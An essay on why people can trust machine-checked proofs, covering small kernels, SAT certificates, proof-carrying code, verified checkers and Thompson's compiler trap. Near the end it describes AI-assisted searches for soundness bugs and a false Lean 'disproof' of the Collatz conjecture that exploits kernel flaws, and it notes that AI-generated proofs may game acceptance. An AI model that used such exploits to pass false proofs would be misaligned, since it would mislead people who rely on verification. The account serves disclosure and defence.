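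An LCF-style system also throws proofs away, though its kernel has checked every step. The two designs can be combined by having the kernel record each step. Lean works with written-out proofs, and software can export them to a file for any other kernel to check. The Lean Kernel Arena, Lean's website for testing kernels, had 36 entries in late November 2026, in languages that included Rust, Haskell and COBOL. Its largest valid test is the 5.9-gigabyte file for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Another test is a 1.5-gigabyte file of proofs about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. Milner couldn't have stored either file, but the official kernel checks the first in about 34 minutes of processor time and the second in about 11.

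### How small the kernels are

HOL Light has one of the smallest kernels. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) puts it at a few hundred lines of code, which implement ten inference rules and three axioms. Nanoda, an external checker for Lean written in Rust, has fewer than 5,000 lines. At a minute per line, a person could read HOL Light's kernel in about a day and nanoda in about two working weeks.

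Part of the difference comes from the logics, since Lean's has more complicated rules and needs a kernel that can calculate. Barendregt and Wiedijk admit that a checker with such calculation built in fits de Bruijn's criterion somewhat less well, but they consider it justified because the basic steps of computation are simple.

A small checker saves effort only if the proofs are longer than the checker. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, repeats a remark by J Moore, who helped design the early prover NQTHM. Moore said that NQTHM's code was longer than all the proofs it had checked combined until Shankar used it to check Gödel's first theorem. Before then, anyone who wanted to believe the theorems it had checked would have done better to read the proofs than the code.

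The proof of the Kepler conjecture is at the other extreme. Johannes Kepler stated in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the familiar pyramid stacking. Ferguson and Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. The referees became strongly convinced that the approach was right, and the full proof appeared in 2006 even though they could not check every step. Hales then led a project to write the proof out formally. The central part takes about five hours to check from its original scripts, or forty minutes from a recorded proof. The hardest calculation takes about 5,000 hours, nearly seven months on one processor.

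A reader can't repeat seven months of calculation by hand but can read the few hundred lines of code in HOL Light's kernel. But the proof was too big for a single run of HOL Light, so the central theorem assumes the results of two bodies of calculation. Hales and colleagues proved one in separate HOL Light sessions and the other in Isabelle. The reader therefore also has to trust Isabelle's kernel and confirm that the statements proved in the different sessions match.

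### A certificate for four clauses

A proof certificate doesn't have to come from a proof assistant. The programs that produce the largest ones are SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which says that at least one of several things holds. Here are four clauses about two variables:

1. (a or b)
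2. (a or not b)
3. (not a or b)
4. (not a or not b)

No setting satisfies all four clauses, since each excludes a different one of the four possible settings. With two variables a reader can check this by trying them all, but with 300 variables there are more settings than atoms in the observable universe. A solver that reports "no solution" therefore has to supply evidence that is easier to check.

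A common kind of certificate is a list of new clauses, each of which should follow from the original formula and the clauses listed before it. The last is the empty clause, which no setting satisfies because it contains nothing that could be true. If it follows from the original formula, the formula has no solution. For the four clauses above, the certificate contains only "(a)" and the empty clause.

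To check a new clause, the program assumes that every item in it is false and looks for a contradiction. It uses only unit propagation, the rule that when all but one of the items in a clause are false, the remaining item must be true.

| New clause | Assumption | Unit propagation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | a is false | Clause 1 makes b true. Clause 2 then has nothing true in it | Contradiction, so the checker adds (a) |
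| Empty clause | None | The new clause (a) makes a true. Clause 3 makes b true. Clause 4 then has nothing true in it | Contradiction, so the checker accepts the certificate |

The certificate needs the clause (a) because without it, every clause available to the checker has two literals. Unit propagation then cannot start, so the checker would reject a certificate that contained only the empty clause. The solver has to find intermediate clauses that make every step this easy to check.

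Suppose a bug makes the solver ignore the difference between clauses 3 and 4, and it produces the same certificate for a formula that contains only clauses 1 to 3. The clause (a) still passes. At the empty clause, the checker sets a and b to true, finds no contradiction and rejects the certificate. The rejection is correct because setting both variables to true satisfies the three clauses.

### Two hundred terabytes

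The most famous certificate of this kind is about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with 3² + 4² = 5². The question was whether you can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Paulson calls the result a dramatic demonstration of what SAT solvers can do.

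They gave each number a variable that is true for red and false for blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives two clauses, one that is true if at least one of the three numbers is red and one that is true if at least one is blue. The certificate that the clauses for the numbers up to 7,825 have no solution took up 200 terabytes, but trying every colouring would have meant testing 2^7,825 of them, a number with 2,356 digits.

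The positive result needs hardly any evidence. A colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 is a list of 7,824 reds and blues, which fits in under a kilobyte, and a short program can check every triple. Safety claims, which rule out every bad case, are more like the claim about 7,825.

The checker for such a certificate is still a program, and a fast one can be complicated because it has to search millions of clauses for the next one to use. One remedy is a longer certificate, in a format that Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each new clause is followed by a list of the earlier clauses needed to check it, in order. For the example above, the list for (a) would be "1, 2". The checker no longer has to search, which made it much easier to write checkers simple enough to prove correct.

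Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later verified the result about Pythagorean triples in Rocq, using a checker they had proved correct. They also proved that the clauses express the colouring problem, which a certificate checker can't establish.

### Programs that carry their own proofs

A program can also come with a certificate. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea, called proof-carrying code, at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1990s. They wanted a computer to be able to run a stranger's program at full speed without having to trust the stranger. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for instance a list of the parts of memory that a program may read. Whoever supplies a program must attach a proof that it obeys the policy, and the receiving computer checks that proof before running the program.

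1. It goes through the program's instructions and works out a formula, called the verification condition, whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
2. It checks that the attached proof really is a proof of that formula.
3. If so, it runs the program without monitoring it further.

Suppose a program is allowed to read only a table with ten entries, numbered 0 to 9. It takes a whole number x, divides it by 10 and reads the entry whose number is the remainder. The verification condition is that this remainder always lies between 0 and 9, which is easy to prove.

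Now suppose an attacker changes the 10 to 11 in transit. The receiver derives the condition from the program that arrived, so the condition becomes that the remainder of x divided by 11 always lies between 0 and 9. This is false for x = 10, and the old proof does not prove it. Proof-carrying code guarantees only that the program obeys the policy, so if the attacker changes the 10 to 5 and attaches a new proof, the program will run and give wrong answers, but it will still never read outside the table.

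The receiver has to work out the condition, because a supplier who chose it could attach a valid proof of something irrelevant. The software that does this therefore belongs to the trusted base, and it may not be small. Andrew Appel objected in 2001 that in one commercial version it ran to about 23,000 lines of C. He proposed describing the processor's instructions in the logic, so that the supplier would have to prove safety directly from that description.

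A proof is also different from a digital signature, which shows who sent a program or which tool approved it. Pollack rejects a proposal to use cryptographic certificates as evidence that some proof tool has checked a theorem, because he thinks a checker should accept a theorem only after checking a proof of it. Checking proofs directly is attractive for programs written by AI systems, because the receiver doesn't have to judge the systems' honesty or competence.

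The supplier may fail to produce a certificate, because one exists only for something that a person or program has managed to prove. Necula and Lee's policies were mostly about memory, where proofs tend to be short and programs can often generate them.

### A weak verifier and a strong prover

A small program can check the work of a much more powerful one because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, De Bruijn mentions that 239 × 4,649 = 1,111,111. Finding these factors by trying the primes in order takes 52 attempts, but checking them takes only one multiplication.

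Computer scientists call the class of problems with this feature NP. In an NP problem, every "yes" answer has a reasonably short piece of evidence, called a witness, that a program can check quickly. For a SAT problem, the witness is a setting of the variables that satisfies every clause. The verifier can be very weak, even if the prover searched for years to find the witness. The definition does not require such evidence for "no" answers, and most researchers think some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate of any kind.

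A verifier can do more if it can question the prover and toss coins. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these interactive proofs in 1985, and László Babai independently proposed a similar idea. The central technique is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990. It lets a prover convince a verifier that a very long sum has a certain value without the verifier adding it up.

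Here is one round for the single clause (a or b). The prover claims that exactly three of the four settings of a and b satisfy it. Let x stand for a and y for b, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and let g(x, y) = x + y − xy. Then g is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false, so the prover is claiming that the four values of g add up to 3. The prover and the verifier both calculate with remainders after division by the prime 101.

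1. The prover adds up the two values of y and leaves x open. The result is s(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = x + 1, which the prover sends.
2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the claimed total. It does, since 1 + 2 = 3.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and works out s(5) = 6.
4. The claim that remains is g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6, which has one variable fewer. With only one variable left, the verifier can check it directly: 5 + 1 = 6.

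The formula for g gives an answer at 5 even though 5 is not a truth value, which lets the verifier catch a cheating prover. Suppose the prover claims that the total is 4. The true s(x) would fail at step 2, so the prover has to send something else, such as 2x + 1, which passes because 1 + 3 = 4. But the lines 2x + 1 and x + 1 agree only at x = 0. At the random number 5, the prover's line gives 11 while the true sum is 6, so the verifier detects the mismatch. The false claim goes undetected only if the verifier picks 0, which has a probability of 1 in 101. A large enough prime makes this probability as small as desired.

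With 100 variables the sum has about 10³⁰ terms. The prover has to compute all of it, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and a single evaluation of g at the end. Adi Shamir extended the method in 1990 and proved that a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with limited memory but no limit on time. That includes "no" answers to SAT problems. Gumbau Mezquita shows that searching all the states of a finite AI system is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. That difficulty does not by itself prevent a much weaker verifier from checking the answer, provided a prover is strong enough to find it.

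The verifier must choose its random number after the prover has sent the line. A prover who knew that the number would be 5 could send 57x + 24. This gives 24 + 81 = 105 for step 2, which leaves a remainder of 4, and 309 at x = 5, which leaves a remainder of 6, so the false claim would pass. Pollack points out that a written record of a probabilistic proof is not convincing on its own, because the author may have made up the coin tosses. Practical systems usually calculate the "random" numbers from a scrambled version of the prover's message. This makes a written certificate possible again, but its reliability depends on an assumption about cryptography.

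### What it is to believe a machine-checked proof

Pollack asks how computer files said to contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem could give a reader reason to believe the theorem. He holds that belief comes from a personal experience of understanding, and the proof is far too long for anyone to understand by reading it.

His solution is to separate two questions. The first is whether the files contain a real derivation in the stated formal system. A machine can answer this formal question, and readers can believe the machine if they have read and understood a simple checker, without having to understand the proof itself. The second is whether the statement at the end of the derivation really is Fermat's last theorem, and only people can judge that, as with any specification.

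Readers can still answer the second question without reading the whole proof. They need only the final statement, every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, and any remaining assumptions, because the checker has dealt with the rest. But they see text on a screen, while the checker works with data in memory, so they also have to trust the software that converts one into the other. Pollack complains that people who regard the kernel as the only critical part of an LCF-style system often overlook this. A program that displayed "less than" as "greater than" could mislead every reader even if the kernel had no faults.

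Pollack uses this account to answer De Millo and colleagues, who had said that people can believe a machine's verification only blindly or not at all. He agrees with them that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, and he thinks, plausibly, that people can come to trust checkers the same way. Experts can referee a few simple checkers, run them on different computers and compare the results. Like a theorem, a checker gradually gains credibility as many people read and use it.

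Paulson is less satisfied with relying on checkers alone. To a mathematician who distrusts computers, an independent checker is still a large amount of code, so Paulson wants the proof itself to be readable, with a visible structure and explicit intermediate claims. Readable proofs can even expose a wrong definition, because it makes the argument take an unexpected course. In a mailing-list discussion among Makarius, Adams and Nipkow (2016) and others, Adams replied that readability does not help much when the steps are highly automated, as in large parts of the proof of the Kepler conjecture. The 200-terabyte certificate is an even clearer case. Readability is worth having where possible, but people have to rely on the checker for the largest proofs.

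Pollack had hoped to reduce believing a formal proof to the same issues as believing an ordinary one, and he concludes that he did not entirely succeed. Readers of an ordinary proof rely on their own brains, but readers who use a checker also rely on a processor, and so on physical theories that people have tested by experiment but cannot confirm by thought alone. He finds it slightly paradoxical that people demand more justification for the computer than for their own nervous system, which can also misread a symbol or forget a line.

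Pollack also faces the regress of verifiers, because a proof that the compiler, operating system and processor design are correct would itself need a trusted checker. He suggests in a footnote that a very simple computer, one that people could understand directly, might check the verification of a more realistic one.

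## Proof checkers that have been proved correct

A kernel of a few hundred lines is short enough to read and to verify. In 2006 John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, came close to proving its kernel correct using HOL Light itself. Other teams have since gone further, and some of their proofs extend to the machine code that the processor runs.

### HOL Light verified in HOL Light

HOL Light implements higher-order logic (HOL). By Gödel's second theorem, HOL cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Harrison therefore proved two results that come close to such a proof, one by removing an axiom from the logic he was verifying and the other by adding an axiom to the logic he was using.

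Both proofs build a model of HOL. HOL sorts everything into types. It starts with the truth values and the "individuals", and for any types A and B there is a type of functions from A to B. A model assigns a set to each type. If the axioms are true in the model, and every rule leads from true statements to true statements, then every theorem is true in the model. "False" is not true in the model, so it has no proof.

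The difficulty is finding enough sets. HOL's axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many individuals. Without it, one individual is enough. There are two truth values, four functions from truth values to truth values, 16 functions from those four to the truth values, and so on. Every type gets a finite set, and all these sets fit inside a single infinite one. Full HOL has such a set, so HOL Light can prove that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.

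With the axiom of infinity, the individuals form an infinite set. The functions from individuals to truth values form a larger set, the functions from those to truth values a larger one still, and so on without end. HOL cannot prove that any set is big enough to hold them all, so Harrison added an axiom that such a set exists. This is a modest assumption, because standard set theory proves it. The rest of the proof is almost the same as before.

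Even a proof about a weakened logic covers the bugs that worried Harrison most, which involve renaming variables. For example, suppose a function accepts any x and returns y. Since y can be anything, a user may replace it with another expression, including x. A careless kernel would then produce the function that accepts x and returns x, which is a different function. A correct kernel first renames the function's own x. Past bugs of this kind led to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so the weaker result is enough to rule them out.

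Harrison listed the gaps in his proof. It left out the rules that let users define new constants and types. He also translated the OCaml code into logic by hand, and the translation ignored some features of the language. One of these was a known hole that, at the time, let an OCaml program change the characters in a piece of text after creating it. Hales (2014), in *Developments in Formal Proofs*, explains that somebody could use this to edit a theorem so that it stated something other than what the kernel had proved.

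### Down to the machine code

Kumar, Arthan and colleagues closed several of these gaps in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. Their proof, written in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, covers the rules for definitions and adds no axiom. Their consistency theorem for full HOL has the form "if there is a universe of sets that obeys these axioms and contains an infinite set, then HOL is consistent". They assume about as much as Harrison did, but they state the assumption in the theorem, so anyone can see which results depend on it.

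They could prove the soundness of the rules without assuming that such a universe exists. A rule is sound if it leads from true statements to true statements in every model, and this can hold even if there are no models. Gödel's theorem limits only the step from soundness to consistency, which requires at least one model.

Kumar and colleagues then wrote each kernel function as a mathematical function in HOL4 and proved that it follows the rules of HOL. For example, one kernel function takes a statement P and returns the theorem "P follows from P". They proved that if this function receives a well-formed expression and returns a theorem, the rules permit that theorem. An automatic tool translated each function into CakeML, a programming language with an exact mathematical definition, and produced a proof that the translation behaves the same way.

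CakeML programs still need a compiler, and the CakeML team has verified one. According to CakeML, the latest version translates a program through eight intermediate languages into machine code for six types of processor. The team used it to build Candle, a verified clone of HOL Light. HOL Light users write their tactics as programs and run them alongside the kernel, so Candle has to contain the compiler and use it during each session. The main theorem in *Candle* (2025), which covers all of this, is that every fact the machine-code program exports is valid in higher-order logic.

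Milawa, a theorem prover by Jared Davis, was proved correct in a different way. Kookamara's *Milawa* describes a series of increasingly powerful checkers. The first, A, is simple enough for people to verify by reading and discussing it, which is the "social process" that De Millo and colleagues thought program verification could never have. A then checks a proof that the next checker, B, accepts only formulas that A would accept. B does the same for C, and so on up to a full theorem prover. This lets people use a much more convenient checker while relying on A, though it doesn't make A any more trustworthy.

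In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis later verified Milawa using a separate prover, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel, 2,000 lines of Lisp, follows that logic. They combined this with an earlier proof about the machine code of a Lisp system to show that Milawa prints only true theorems when it runs on that system. They needed no extra assumption about sets because Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL.

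### Rocq and Lean

Rocq and Lean have richer logics than HOL Light, which makes their kernels harder to verify. The MetaRocq project, formerly MetaCoq, has developed a verified checker for Rocq in Rocq. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro compares it with his own project. MetaRocq's checker rejects every bad proof, and it has also been proved complete, which means that it accepts every good proof in the part of the logic it covers. At the time, however, it could not check Rocq's standard library because it lacked two features the library uses.

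MetaRocq's proof assumes that every calculation in Rocq's logic eventually ends. Rocq can't prove this, because a proof would imply Rocq's own consistency. The project also assumes, without proof, that the kernel correctly decides whether recursive definitions are acceptable. That part of the kernel has had soundness bugs before, so the proof leaves out one of the places where a fault is most likely.

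For Lean4Lean, Carneiro first wrote a complete checker for Lean in Lean, and then started to prove it correct. The checker can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and its dependencies. This took 58.8 minutes, about a third longer than the 44.5 minutes taken by the official C++ kernel, which is a small slowdown for a second check.

The proof is less complete than the program. Carneiro has proved that the four central functions do what they should if several conjectures about Lean's rules are true. One conjecture is that an expression cannot have two really different types. The proof of this in his master's thesis turned out to have an error. He still believes the conjecture, and the thesis's argument that Lean is consistent doesn't need it. He has not yet verified the treatment of inductive types, which Lean uses to define the whole numbers and much else. He also hasn't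 verified the function that adds a new theorem to the list of accepted ones, without which the kernel is useless.

Gödel's theorem limits this project too. Carneiro doubts that anyone can prove in Lean that the checker always finishes, since such proofs tend to need assumptions about as strong as Lean itself. Some calculations in Lean's logic are also known to run forever, so he made the checker stop with an error after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, which is enough for all of Mathlib. Stopping early can make the checker reject a valid proof but never accept an invalid one.

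The unfinished proof has already exposed a soundness bug in Lean. Lean stores with each expression a number that shows whether the expression contains variables from its surroundings. The number had only 20 bits, so it could not exceed 1,048,575. When it overflowed, the program printed an error message and continued with the value 0, which means "no such variables". The kernel could then treat an expression that depends on a variable as constant, and a user could exploit a variant of this to make Lean accept that two different things are equal. Carneiro found the bug, which no test had caught, because he couldn't prove a statement that should have been true.

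Lean's developers fixed the bug, but Lean4Lean's proof still relies on an assumption about this number that is false for some enormous expressions. The program can never build those expressions, but that cannot be proved within Lean's logic. The proof cannot be treated as final until someone repairs this part.

### Building up from the processor

Metamath Zero (Carneiro, 2019) is an attempt to build a checker that was designed from the start to be verified. Carneiro lists five levels at which a correctness proof could stop: a mathematical version of the code, the code in a formally defined language, the machine code, the logic gates of the computer, and the process that manufactures the chip.

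He chose machine code for the common x86-64 processors on Linux because a proof about it is useful to anyone whose processor follows the same instruction set. A proof about logic gates would hold for only one chip design, and manufacturers keep most of their designs secret.

The checker runs as a separate program and treats the proof file as something an attacker may have written. It can check more than 34,000 proofs in set theory in about 0.2 seconds. In 2019 the proof of its correctness was still under way.

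The table compares these projects. Each also assumes that the prover doing the work accepted only real proofs.

| Checker | What the proof establishes | Proved in | Main added assumption | Lowest level covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light, first proof | Consistency without the axiom of infinity | HOL Light | None | Hand-made model of the OCaml code, without definitions |
| HOL Light, second proof | Consistency with the axiom of infinity | HOL Light | A larger infinite set exists | The same model |
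| HOL kernel by Kumar and colleagues | Sound rules, including definitions, and code that follows them | HOL4 | For consistency, a suitable universe of sets | CakeML source code |
| Candle | Every exported fact is valid | HOL4 | The same universe of sets | Machine code |
| Milawa | Every printed theorem is true | HOL4 | None about sets | x86 machine code |
| MetaRocq | The checker accepts exactly the right proofs in most of Rocq's logic | Rocq | Calculations end, and recursive definitions get a correct check | The checker's source code |
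| Metamath Zero | The checker accepts only real proofs (unfinished in 2019) | Metamath Zero | The model of the processor and Linux is right | x86-64 machine code |
| Lean4Lean | The central functions follow Lean's rules (unfinished) | Lean | Conjectures about those rules | Lean source code |

### Does a ring of checkers support more than its members?

Yampolskiy objected to McCarthy's self-check on the grounds that a faulty checker might accept a false proof of its own correctness. The same objection applies to Harrison's proof. Harrison gave much the same answer as McCarthy, but added that HOL Light could write out the proof for Isabelle to check.

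Hales reports that others have since translated the correctness proof automatically into HOL Zero and HOL4, and that both accepted it. He concludes that the danger of self-justification is now minimal. As long as the translation preserves the statement, the result holds if at least one of the three checkers (the original, HOL Zero or HOL4) is sound. Hales and colleagues also used HOL Zero in this way to recheck the main statement of the Kepler conjecture.

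Hales calls the wider arrangement a network of mutual verification. A ring of checkers is much better than a checker that verifies itself, though the arrangement sounds circular. Suppose A accepts a proof that B's code is correct, B accepts one about C, C accepts one about A, and their logics can be trusted. If A's code is correct, then B's is too, and so is C's. The same argument works from any starting point, so either all three are correct or all three are faulty.

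If each of the three checkers had a 1 in 100 chance of a fault beforehand, and the faults were independent, the chance that all three are faulty would be about 1 in a million. It would be even lower because each faulty checker must also happen to accept a false proof about the next. For a single checker that verifies itself, the same argument shows only that the checker is correct if it is correct.

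The figure depends heavily on the three being independent. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that something, such as a mistake in a shared definition of "correct", would mislead all three, the ring could not reduce the risk below that. Lean4Lean shows how easily independence is lost. Carneiro copied the structure of the official kernel closely so that a proof about his version would also be evidence about the original. The two therefore share many peculiarities, and a fault discovered in 2026 affected both.

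A ring also can't establish that its members' logics are consistent. Suppose A's logic proved B's consistent and B's proved A's consistent. A's logic could then prove that if it contained a contradiction, B's logic could confirm this by calculation. B's logic would then prove both that A's is consistent and that it isn't, making B's inconsistent, which A's has ruled out. So A's logic would have proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. A ring can therefore support its members' code, which is the part Paulson thinks toolmakers should worry about, but not their axioms.

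The existing network is centred on HOL4 rather than really being a ring, since Kumar and colleagues, Myreen and Davis, and the Candle team all proved their results there. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach, 2020) also uses HOL4 to prove the consistency of Isabelle's version of higher-order logic, again assuming that a suitable universe of sets exists. HOL4's own code is unverified. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the objection that using HOL4 only moves the trust to another prover. They answer that HOL4 can export its proofs, so a doubter can check them with another tool.

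Perhaps the best argument that self-verification has value despite its circularity is that it keeps finding mistakes. Kumar and colleagues found several errors in an earlier formal description of what HOL statements mean. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach found two fixable mistakes in the handwritten proof they were following. MetaRocq exposed a bug in Rocq, and Lean4Lean exposed one in Lean.

### A compiler with a hidden trap

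A proof about a checker's source code does not protect against a compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed this in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His attack has three steps.

1. Change the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
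3. Compile this source code once, install the resulting binary, and put the original, clean source code back.

Compiling the clean compiler's source with the installed binary now produces another compiler with both traps. The traps survive every rebuild but appear in no source code, so reading the source will never reveal them. An attacker could use the same trick to make a proof checker accept one chosen false theorem, and the proof that the checker's source code is correct would still be valid.

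David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a test for such traps, and described it in 2005 and in a 2009 dissertation. Let S be the compiler's source code and X the suspect binary, which its makers say they got by compiling S with itself. The test needs a second compiler, T.

1. Compile S with T, which gives a binary Y. Its bytes differ from X's, because T translates programs differently, but Y should behave as S prescribes.
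2. Compile S with Y, which gives a binary Z.
3. Compare Z with X, bit by bit.

Suppose a compiler X was made by compiling its source code S with X itself. To check X for a trap that isn't in S, one can compile S with another compiler T to get Y, then compile S with Y to get Z. If X is honest, X and Y are both translations of S, so they produce the same output from the same input. Compiling S with X gives X, so compiling S with Y must also give X, which means Z is identical to X. If X has a trap and T doesn't, Y and Z have no trap, so Z differs from X.

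The test assumes that T translates S faithfully. T may have other bugs, and even other traps, as long as they don't affect S. To defeat the test, an attacker has to plant a matching trap in every compiler that a suspicious person might use as T. The test uses the same idea as rechecking a proof in another prover, and it fails in the same way if the two compilers share a fault. The compiler must also give identical output every time, so it can't add the date, for instance. Wheeler tried the test on four compilers, one of which was a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. A match shows only that X corresponds to S, so somebody still has to read S or verify it.

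CakeML answers Thompson's attack more directly, because its compiler can compile itself. Kumar (2016) describes how the team did this inside HOL4, so that a theorem covers the resulting machine code as well as the source. A trap in that binary would contradict the theorem. But HOL4 also runs as a binary that some ordinary compiler produced. An attacker would have to put the trap there instead, and make HOL4 accept an invalid proof that other provers, built with other compilers, can recheck.

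One can also start from a binary small enough for a patient person to check by hand. In 2023 the GNU Guix project, which distributes free software, announced that it could build its packages, more than 22,000 of them, starting from a program of 357 bytes. That program does little more than turn pairs of typed digits into bytes. People use it to build a slightly better tool, then an assembler, then a simple compiler, and so on up to a modern one. However, the project still used a much larger ready-made program to manage the builds, and everything ran on an existing operating system.

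### Processors and particles

Pollack wanted a simple, understandable computer for checking proofs, and something close to it already exists. In 2019 Andreas Lööw, Ramana Kumar and colleagues verified a small processor called Silver and connected the proof to the CakeML compiler. Their method can prove theorems about compilers and proof checkers that hold down to the level of the processor's circuit description. They also ran the verified programs on a real circuit board.

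A circuit description is still a text. Other software turns it into a layout or configuration for a chip, and a factory makes the chip. No theorem about the text can establish that the factory made what the text describes, or that nobody tampers with the chip afterwards.

Different kinds of hardware fault need different remedies. A design fault affects every chip of the same type. Intel's Pentium processor of 1994 divided certain pairs of numbers incorrectly, and repeating the division on another Pentium gave the same wrong answer. Proving the design correct can prevent this kind of fault. A manufacturing defect may affect a single chip. In 2021, Google engineers reported finding a few faulty processor cores for every several thousand machines. Such a core can make the same error repeatedly without any warning, and the remedy is to repeat the calculation on a different machine.

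Particles that strike a computer's memory cause random errors, at a rate that depends on altitude. A fast checker leaves less time for errors to occur. At the rate Hales used for the long algebra calculation, a gigabyte of memory has about a 1 in 125 chance of an error in an hour, but only about 1 in 2 million in the 0.2 seconds that Metamath Zero takes to check its library. Most such errors would crash the program or have no effect, and an error would do harm only if it turned a rejection into an acceptance.

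### What people still have to believe

Milawa and Candle are the clearest counterexamples to Calude and Müller's claim that nobody can prove a prover correct. But their correctness proofs, like the others, depend on three things that the proofs can't establish.

People have to trust a logic, which for most of the provers above is higher-order logic or something comparable to set theory. If set theory were inconsistent, a large part of mathematics would be undermined along with these checkers, so this is probably the assumption engineers need to worry about least.

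They also have to believe that the mathematical model of the processor matches the processor. People write these models from the manufacturers' manuals, which can be unclear or wrong. They can test a model by running many instructions on a real chip and comparing the results with the model's, but they can't try every combination.

Finally, they have to believe that the particular machine they used worked properly at the time, which, as Fetzer argued, no proof can guarantee. Another verified checker adds little support for any of these beliefs unless it uses a different logic, processor model or machine.

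## Attacks on proof checkers and what a second checker adds

Most people check their proofs with kernels that nobody has fully verified, and occasionally such a kernel accepts a proof of a false statement. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, who work on MetaRocq, reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, now called Rocq.

That figure counts discoveries, so it depends on how hard people look. For most of Coq's history few people looked hard, since a mathematician gains nothing from a proof of False. AI systems have made the search easier. In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of False for about 72 hours. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda (the external checker for Lean), one in Lean4Lean and none in Lean's official kernel. People would have needed about seven years to find as many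 in Rocq at the earlier rate of one a year.

These counts don't show which system is safest, because the model had unequal expert hints to work with. The count for Lean's official kernel was zero, but Lean's developers later fixed at least six soundness bugs in it between late July and mid-September.

Most of these bugs appear only on inputs that no honest user would write, so they matter more if somebody is trying to exploit them.

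### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, who had worked on CakeML and the verified checker Candle, published a Lean "disproof" of a famous conjecture that was still open, produced with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. According to Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Lean also reported that the result depended on no axioms.

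On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later, according to their *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The release notes (Lean, 2026) give the same date for the corrected version, 4.32.2.

The fault was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which define a kind of object by the ways of building it. A tree, for example, can be a label together with a list of smaller trees. The type of trees then appears inside the type of lists, so Lean's kernel generates an extra type that stands for "list of trees". Some types also have a phantom parameter, which none of their parts uses. The generated type left out whatever was in that position, so the kernel never checked it, and an attacker could put a meaningless expression there.

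In ordinary use, another part of Lean catches such an expression before it reaches the kernel. Kumar's proof bypassed that part with a small program that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

nanoda did check the position that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. Some expressions take one component out of a structure, such as the first number out of a pair, and nanoda did not check that the expression named the right kind of structure. Kumar's proof therefore hid, in the place where the official kernel never looked, an expression that nanoda looked at and wrongly accepted. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel, because its handling of inductive types is a port of the official code.

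Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for the official kernel, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

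De Moura had claimed in March that an exploit against one kernel fails against the other, and an arithmetic bug from 2022 supports him, since nanoda caught it. There is also good reason to expect this even when an attacker has a bug in each kernel. If a proof contains a separate line to exploit each bug, each kernel accepts the line aimed at it but rejects the line aimed at the other, so the proof fails in both. The attacker has to find a way to make the two exploits work together. Kumar's proof could do so because the official kernel ignored the place that contained the exploit against nanoda.

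Brossard concluded that independent rechecking had not been enough against this flaw. Lean's developers answer that rechecking still works, because the attack needed a different bug in each of two programs, but that people who rely on it need current versions of both. An up-to-date nanoda does reject Kumar's proof, but updates only remove bugs that somebody has reported, and an attacker may be the first to find one. De Moura seems to agree, since Brossard quotes him as commenting, "This is going to keep happening."

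Kumar intended any deception to be brief. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, he used the proof to publicise his company, which uses Candle, and any reviewer, including Anthropic's model Claude, could find the cheat. But the bug was serious enough that VulnCheck gave it a number in the public register of security vulnerabilities, which usually lists faults in software such as browsers and web servers (*Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, 2026).

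### Four ways to check a Lean proof

The Lean manual separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. This makes sense because a model that has learned to get proofs accepted won't necessarily produce valid ones.

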